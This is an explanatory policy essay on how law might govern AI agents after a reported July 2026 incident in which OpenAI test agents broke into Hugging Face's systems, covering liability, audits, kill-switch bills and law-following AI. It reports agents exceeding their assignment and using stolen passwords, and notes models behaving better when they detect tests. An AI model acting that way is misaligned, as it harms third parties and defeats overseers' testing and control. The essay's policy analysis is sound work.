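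The groups rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private parties ask a court to stop unlawful or unfair business practices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), they call five practices unlawful, including developing superintelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves. Much of their evidence comes from the companies' leaders. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%.

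The groups first have to show that they lost money or property because of the companies' conduct. California voters added this condition in 2004 to stop people from suing over practices that had not affected them. In 2023 the state's supreme court made the condition easier for organisations to satisfy by accepting that staff time spent responding to a practice can count as a loss.

The larger difficulty is finding a law that the companies broke by building powerful models. An executive's forecast of disaster is good evidence that the danger was foreseeable, but making such a forecast is not an offence. The groups can also argue that the practice is unfair, which is a looser standard. But California judges may refuse to apply that standard when a case would require them to settle complicated economic policy, as a request to halt a whole industry surely would. A request to stop particular tests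 until the company had isolated them properly would have a better chance.

As of 13 November, no judge had ruled on the allegations and no defendant had responded. California normally gives defendants 30 days to respond after they receive the complaint, so the first responses are probably not due until mid-December.

### Did AI companies ask for a liability exemption?

In September 2026 Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, told a congressional committee that AI companies wanted a liability exemption and should not get one. He said "the best way to guarantee safety" is to make creators "liable for what they build and generate" (Bracken, 2026, *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). A week later he called the Hugging Face intrusion the "responsibility of the OpenAI management" (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*).

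Bessent was responding to an essay in which Amodei had called for companies to slow down together. Amodei asked for a different waiver. In *Don't Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers*, Wright (2026) quotes him asking the government "for antitrust reasons" to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, so rivals who jointly decide to delay new products risk a lawsuit. Amodei's waiver would have protected those talks, but it would not have excused a company whose agents broke into someone's computers.

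Some senators had already tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). It is reasonable to oppose an exemption, because companies could use safety talks to divide up the market. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said people should be "deeply suspicious" of the idea, and Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said the companies didn't currently need a waiver to work together on safety.

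Bessent was wrong to describe Amodei's request as one for a limit on liability, but the accusation had more basis in OpenAI's case. OpenAI had supported an Illinois bill that, as Wright describes it, would protect developers from liability for "critical harms" such as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people. Wright compares this to social media companies' use of Section 230.

Other proposals in Congress would increase liability. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan push for civil and criminal liability for both makers and users of advanced models. A House Democrat published a draft bill in October to make it easier to sue developers for damages, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

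A limit on liability can be reasonable if victims get something in return. Since 1957 American law has capped what nuclear power companies must pay after an accident, but it also makes them carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund. Without a similar guarantee, a bill like the one in Illinois would take rights away from the victims existing law protects best. These are injured people and the families of those killed, who do not face the rule that keeps so many claims for lost money out of court. Defeating such a bill would not help Hugging Face, because the bill does not cover the kind of losses the company suffered.

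## Can the law act before the harm is done?

To act before an AI agent does harm, the law can require tests, safety plans or outside checks before a company sells the agent or even runs it. Governments already do this for new medicines and driverless cars. But many AI laws and bills apply only once a company releases a model, and the July intrusion at Hugging Face began in a test that included a model OpenAI never meant to release. People also disagree about whether governments should act early at all.

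### The argument over acting early

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, argues for "permissionless innovation", the idea that people should be free to try new technologies unless somebody can show that the technologies will do serious harm. In his view, rules written in advance often guard against harms that never happen, and nobody can count the useful products they prevent. If California had strictly enforced its old limousine rules, for example, people could not have driven paying passengers in their own cars. Thierer would rather use lawsuits and existing law to correct problems as they appear.

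Thierer makes an exception for harm that is probable, immediate and either irreversible or catastrophic. Whether the exception applies therefore depends largely on whether anyone can undo the damage. Hugging Face could replace its stolen passwords, but it cannot be sure of recovering every copy of a private file. If an agent shut down a hospital's equipment and a patient died, a lawsuit could not reverse the death.

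The case for acting early depends on good tests as well as serious dangers. Suppose an agent would bring its users $10 million of benefits a month but has a 10% chance of containing a dangerous flaw. Two months of testing would find the flaw, at a cost of $20 million in delayed benefits. If the flaw would cause damage that costs $50 million to repair, the expected loss from skipping the tests is only $5 million, so the developer should release the agent and fix any problem later. If it would cause $500 million of permanent damage, the expected loss is $50 million and testing is worthwhile. But if the tests would catch only a third of such flaws, they would save about $17 million on average, less than the delay costs.

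Muddling through also depends on the first accident being small enough to learn from. That is less likely with agents, because one flawed model can run as thousands of copies at once.

Gary Marchant, who popularised the idea of the pacing problem, wants governance to become faster and more flexible. He favours laws that expire, regular reviews, and "soft law", meaning codes of conduct and technical standards that the government does not directly enforce. Companies can adopt a code in weeks. In September 2026, three state legislators who had written early AI safety laws asked the leading AI companies to negotiate a safety pact with outside checks, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). They thought AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act, but they did not regard the pact as a substitute for legislation.

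Soft law, such as a voluntary code of conduct, works well when lawmakers can later pass a binding rule to correct a company that ignored the code. It is weaker against irreversible harm, because the least careful company has the most reason not to sign, and a later rule can't undo the damage.

Some scholars think "law lags" is a misleading description of political choices. Meg Leta Jones of Georgetown University argued in 2018 that it presents technology as an outside force that law can only react to. Her colleague Julie Cohen argues that law helped build today's internet companies, partly by protecting them from liability. On this view, a legislature that has "failed to keep up" has often chosen to let other people bear the risk. That choice matters most when the harm cannot be undone.

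The response to the July intrusion supports them. A draft bill to let the government shut down dangerous AI systems is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion (Virtualization & Cloud Review, 2026). By September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, 2026). Congress evidently could write bills quickly. But it could not agree on one, and President Trump opposed regulation (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). A legislature that recognises that delay is a choice still has to decide when to act, and it faces Collingridge's dilemma of having to decide before the harms are clear.

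### Approval before release

Under an approval rule, a company would need a regulator's permission before selling an agent. The regulator might test the shopping agent that copied a rival's price list by giving it ordinary tasks on a simulated web with passwords left in public files. It might refuse permission if the agent used them. Senator Mark Warner proposed something similar shortly before OpenAI disclosed its role in July. Under his plan, the National Security Agency would test the most powerful models before release, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026).

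An agent, unlike a medicine, changes after approval. The startup that sells the shopping agent can give it new tools or instructions at any time, and a model that is safe with a search engine may be unsafe with a browser that can log in to websites. Requiring approval for every change would delay even security fixes, but without any further approvals the original one would soon mean little. Legislators usually compromise by requiring a new check after a "substantial" change, so someone has to decide which changes qualify.

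A rule requiring approval before release would not have covered the July test either. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill in the U.S. Senate, defines "deploy" as giving access to a system outside the developer's custody, and OpenAI had not done that with its research model.

A government could require approval for dangerous tests instead. American laboratories must register before they work with certain pathogens, even if they never sell anything. Similarly, a developer might have to prove its containment works before removing a model's safeguards and telling the model to practise hacking. A regulator with that power would have had good reason to object when OpenAI resumed its tests on 7 July.

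### Safety duties and outside audits

A safety duty lets a company release its product without permission but requires it to control the risks, as the market access rule requires of stockbrokers. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would make large developers write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The plan would have to explain how the company decides whether to release a model or use it internally, and how it responds to serious incidents. A company that writes its own plan has reason to promise little, so the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements.

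Each year an outside auditor would check whether the developer had followed its plan. A company that followed a bad plan could pass. The largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would therefore also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether the plan was good enough. At least every six months, the verifier would send a report to the government and the company at the same time.

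Verifiers would have a legal right to the records, staff and systems they reasonably need, and would have to disclose any important limits on their access. METR and Redwood Research had no such right at OpenAI, which set the terms of their investigation.

The developer would still pay the verifier, which might hesitate to criticise a valuable client. The bill tries to counter this by requiring verifiers to prove their independence from the AI industry and letting the government revoke their licences. But it also protects them from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, unless their wilful misconduct killed or seriously injured someone. Few firms might accept the work without that protection, but it gives a careless verifier less to lose.

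An audit every six months could easily have missed the two days between the takeover at OpenAI and the new tests. A verifier that monitored the company continuously, as the bill intends, might have seen the June alert and asked why the test was still running. But the verifier's job would be to prevent catastrophes, which the bill defines with the same thresholds as California's SB 53, so it might reasonably have given little attention to an agent stealing passwords.

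### Orders to shut a system down

In June 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, complained that the AI industry "has a gas pedal, but it doesn't have a brake pedal". Many companies had agreed to show the US government their models in advance, but nothing required them to keep a way to switch those models off, according to the BBC's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026).

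The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require companies to be able to cut off a single account, stop a model from running, or shut the whole system down. Its sponsors are Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. The FRONTIER Act includes a separate emergency power.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce |
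| When | After an incident such as loss of control, or unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million of damage | When a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk |
| How long it lasts | No fixed limit | Up to 45 days at first, then 90 days at a time |
| How a company can object | Petition within 48 hours; appeal to a federal court within 60 days | Apply for a hearing within 10 days; go to court once the order is final |
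| Penalty for disobeying | Up to $20 million a day | Up to $10 million a day, and prison for wilful violations |

Both bills generally require a company to obey an order while contesting it, as do California's permit rules for driverless cars. The FRONTIER Act has a stronger safeguard against mistakes, because an order lapses unless the government makes a new finding based on current facts.

The FRONTIER Act would also make its procedure the only way for the government, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. In June the Commerce Department used an export law to keep two Anthropic models off the market for a time, which Lieu called awkward. A single procedure would make the government's power more predictable, but it could leave officials with no power to act on a danger that didn't meet the bill's definition.

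A shutdown order works only if somebody knows there is something to shut down. OpenAI did not link its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion until a week after it had ended. An order would also do little about a model people had already downloaded. Switching off a model that hospitals or banks rely on can also do harm, so under the AI Kill Switch Act, officials are to consider slowing the model down or moving its users to an earlier version.

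### Rules that expire

A temporary rule lets a legislature act before it is sure. Suppose that for 18 months a government required human approval whenever an agent logged in to a new account. Regulators would collect figures on break-ins and on the time people spent approving harmless logins. The legislature could then keep the rule, change it or let it lapse. This follows Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that are easy to correct.

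Expiry has its own risks. A company might wait for the rule to end, or legislators might let a useful rule lapse because they are busy fighting about something else. In September 2025, a US law that encouraged companies to share information about cyberattacks expired during a budget dispute, despite broad support, and Congress took about six weeks to revive it.

Automatic expiry therefore suits rules against reversible harm, where a six-week gap matters less. For irreversible harm, it seems better to require regular reviews but keep the rule in force until somebody repeals it.

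### Agents that refuse to break the law

In *Law-Following AI*, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose building legal limits into the agents themselves, so that an agent is loyal to the person it works for, but only within the law. They contrast this with an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when that serves its boss, much as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit to avoid a police stop. A henchman will commit a crime whenever the benefit to its boss outweighs the risk. Some customers would want to buy such an agent.

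The law would place duties directly on agents without giving them rights or treating them as legal persons. People and companies could still be liable for what their agents do. Legal scholars once imagined programming a few statutes into a computer as fixed rules. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary, because AI models can already read and reason about laws written in ordinary language. A future agent could look up the relevant cases and consult a lawyer when the answer is unclear.

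They care most that agents obey the central parts of criminal and constitutional law and basic tort law, which covers wrongs such as negligence. They are unsure about much of the rest. They do not insist that agents obey every law perfectly, and would consider letting an agent take some legal risks.

The case for checking AI agents before deployment is strongest in government. A human official may refuse an illegal order, but a department staffed by AI agents that obey orders regardless of the law would carry it out. The threat of a lawsuit may not prevent this, because immunity rules often protect officials and the state. In settings like this, O'Keefe and colleagues would require proof that an agent follows the law before anyone could deploy it.

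A law-following shopping agent would have found the rival's password, recognised that using it was probably illegal, and told the shop owner that it couldn't get the prices.

In the July intrusion, many of OpenAI's agents recognised that the attack fell outside their assignment and went ahead anyway, so understanding the rules is not enough. OpenAI had also removed some of the models' safeguards for the test. If developers treat obedience to the law as another safeguard to remove, it will be missing in the most dangerous tests. They shouldn't need to remove it, because attacking a practice target with its owner's permission is legal. An agent that obeys the law could do that and still refuse to attack Hugging Face.

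### How could anyone test this?

Testers could give an agent tasks that it cannot complete lawfully, such as finding a price available only behind someone else's login, and count how often it breaks the law. Lawyers would grade the results. Some tasks would have to look suspicious but be legal, such as an authorised security check, so that an agent could not pass by refusing everything.

Even a perfect test score would not rule out lawbreaking. If an agent breaks no laws in *n* independent tests, statisticians can be 95% confident that its true rate of lawbreaking on such tasks is below about 3/*n*. After 3,000 clean tests, the rate could still be as high as 0.1%. OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents in its July test, and at that rate about ten of them would break the law. Testers would need about 30,000 clean results to be equally confident that the expected number of lawbreaking agents was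 below one.

This calculation also depends on agents behaving the same way in tests as at work. Researchers have found that models can sometimes distinguish tests from real use, and may behave better in tests as a result. Checks would therefore have to continue after deployment, using records of what agents did.

### Vague, conflicting and unjust laws

When a law is vague, an agent can't be sure whether an action is legal. American courts have disagreed for decades about what counts as unauthorised access to a computer, and the appeal in Amazon's case against Perplexity is still pending. An agent that refused whenever there was any doubt would be almost useless, but one that always trusted its own interpretation could repeat the same mistake thousands of times. A reasonable compromise would be to let agents take small legal risks when any harm would be minor and easy to reverse, and to make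 them ask a human about the rest. But that human may be the customer who wants the agent to go ahead, and so may not judge the risk impartially.

Laws can also contradict each other. An American court might order a company to keep customer records that European law requires it to delete. The company's AI agent can't avoid the conflict by doing nothing, because keeping the records breaks the European law. The company would ask its lawyers or go back to the court, and its agent should leave the decision to them.

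Unjust laws are the hardest problem. An American law of 1850 made it a crime to shelter someone who had escaped from slavery, and we now admire the people who broke it. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that laws made democratically are a legitimate basis for controlling AI. That argument is weaker for a law made by people who denied others the vote, and it does not apply to a dictatorship's law requiring everyone to report dissidents.

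A short list of laws would avoid much of this trouble. An agent that refuses to hack, steal or kill does not also have to obey every order a government gives. But the government or developer that wrote the list would gain a good deal of power. Strict obedience would also remove some of the mercy in human enforcement. Police ignore outdated laws, and juries sometimes acquit people who are plainly guilty. This seems a good reason to start with serious crimes that almost every country punishes.

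### Where the rules stand in December 2026

| Measure | Status on 5 December 2026 | Does it cover internal testing? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Partly in force; some duties postponed to 2027 and 2028 | Mostly not |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Partly, through duties on internal use |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Partly, like SB 53 |
| California's SB 813 on outside assessment | Signed; the state has until 2028 to choose the assessors | Aimed at models on the market |
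| US access to models before release | Voluntary; terms unpublished | Apparently not |
| AI Kill Switch Act | In a House committee | Excludes incidents during structured testing |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House; under revision | Yes |
| Australian AI safety law | Planned for 2027 | Not yet known |

#### The EU AI Act

Most of the AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026, but the EU has delayed its rules for high-risk systems. These rules will apply from December 2027 instead of August 2026 for uses such as screening job applicants, and from August 2028 instead of August 2027 for AI built into regulated products. The European Parliament approved the delay in June, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), and EU governments gave final approval by the end of that month, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*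 (2026).

The delay happened partly because companies lacked the technical standards meant to help them comply. The European Commission requested these in 2023. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Even a law passed in good time can therefore go years without the details that make it usable. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and argues that they have mainly given the EU more time.

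The postponement made little difference to the July intrusion. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. An accidental escape from a closed test probably doesn't count as real-world testing. Developers who sign the EU's voluntary code agree to assess the risks of their most powerful models during development, but only for models they intend to sell in Europe.

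#### California and New York

Besides incident reporting, SB 53 requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and information about each new model when they release it. The plan must cover risks from using models inside the company, including the risk that a model evades oversight. Developers must also send the state regular summaries of those internal risks. The law protects employees who report serious dangers, which could help expose a careless test that no outsider knows about.

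New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties and will also make large developers register with a new state office. Neither law requires a developer to get permission before running a test. The developer has to describe how it manages the danger and then follow that description. As with reporting, a developer could argue that an ordinary break-in falls outside the plan because the laws focus on catastrophes.

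States are also moving towards outside checks. In 2026, Illinois passed the first American law requiring third-party safety auditors. California's SB 813 requires a state agency to choose organisations to assess new models on the market, and a companion law, AB 1405, requires a public register of AI auditors by 2029, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026).

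#### Attempts to override state laws

Congress has not overridden these state laws, though some members keep trying. After the Senate rejected a ten-year halt on state regulation in July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that December directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Lieu's office replied that only Congress can set a national framework that overrides state laws.

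In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan proposed a three-year override of state AI laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their FRONTIER Act is narrower but has no time limit. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. States could still enforce general laws such as negligence, and could regulate businesses that use AI. It is unclear whether the Act would override SB 53, because "new" could mean duties created after the federal law or any duties that go beyond it. If SB 53's rules on internal use were overridden, the FRONTIER Act's own rules would replace them.

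On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would leave in place state laws that are stricter than the federal one, but she has not yet released a new text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. Companies would then have to follow several sets of rules. But removing existing state laws would be risky, because Congress has not yet passed any of these bills.

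#### Access before release

A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework to give the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, as Lawfare, a legal publication, explained in October. The White House described the framework in general terms to a few companies in August but did not publish the details. More than two dozen advocates from the left and right asked for them, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain them.

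The arrangement may be less voluntary than it sounds, since the government had already shown with Anthropic that it could keep a model off the market. But access before release would not help with a model that a company uses only internally. Without seeing the terms, outsiders cannot check whether the framework makes an exception for dangerous internal tests.

#### The shutdown and audit bills

Lieu wants to pass the AI Kill Switch Act before the current Congress ends in early January. He will then become the fourth-ranking Democrat in the House, which should help if he has to reintroduce the bill. The president could also veto any AI bill. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, sees the new Congress as a chance to pass light rules that address the main concerns without holding back innovation.

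As written, the AI Kill Switch Act might not have applied to the July intrusion, because it covers incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and the bill limits the term to tests in a "controlled environment". A lawyer could argue that OpenAI's environment stopped being controlled once the agents escaped. But the bill puts no such limit on "other structured testing", so OpenAI would have a good argument that the exception still applied. TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* also points out that the intrusion might not qualify, even though it helped inspire the bill.

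The bill's second gap is that it applies only to companies that offer their technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. It would therefore miss research models, which earn nothing, and might miss even a popular new model until the following year, unless officials treated it as part of an older product. The Homeland Security Department could fix this when it updated the definitions, but Congress could fix it more reliably by covering any model that costs more than a set amount to train.

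The bill also defines loss of control mainly by the agent's goal. An agent that pursues a goal nobody intended would usually meet the definition. The shopping agent probably would not, because it used an illegal method to pursue the goal its owner had set.

The FRONTIER Act covers internal use much more clearly. Its audits and emergency orders apply even to models that a company never releases. It also counts any loss of control as a reportable incident, whether or not anyone is hurt. Its weakness is that it would take effect slowly. If Congress passed it on 1 January 2027, the Commerce Department would have until the end of June to write the rules, and large developers would have until January 2028 to publish their plans. The largest would not have to hire a verifier until a year after the first verifier received a licence, so the requirement would probably start in mid-2028 or later. At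 their current pace, developers might release several generations of models before the first assessment.

Congress could shorten this delay by applying a few simple duties immediately, such as cutting hacking tests off from the internet and stopping them if an AI agent escapes. The more complicated rules could follow.

#### Australia

The Australian government plans to introduce an AI safety law in 2027, but no draft appears to be public yet. The government will have to decide whether the law covers a foreign company's internal work. The case for the law grew stronger after OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal, but that breach happened during training and evaluation, so a law limited to products on sale in Australia would not have covered it.
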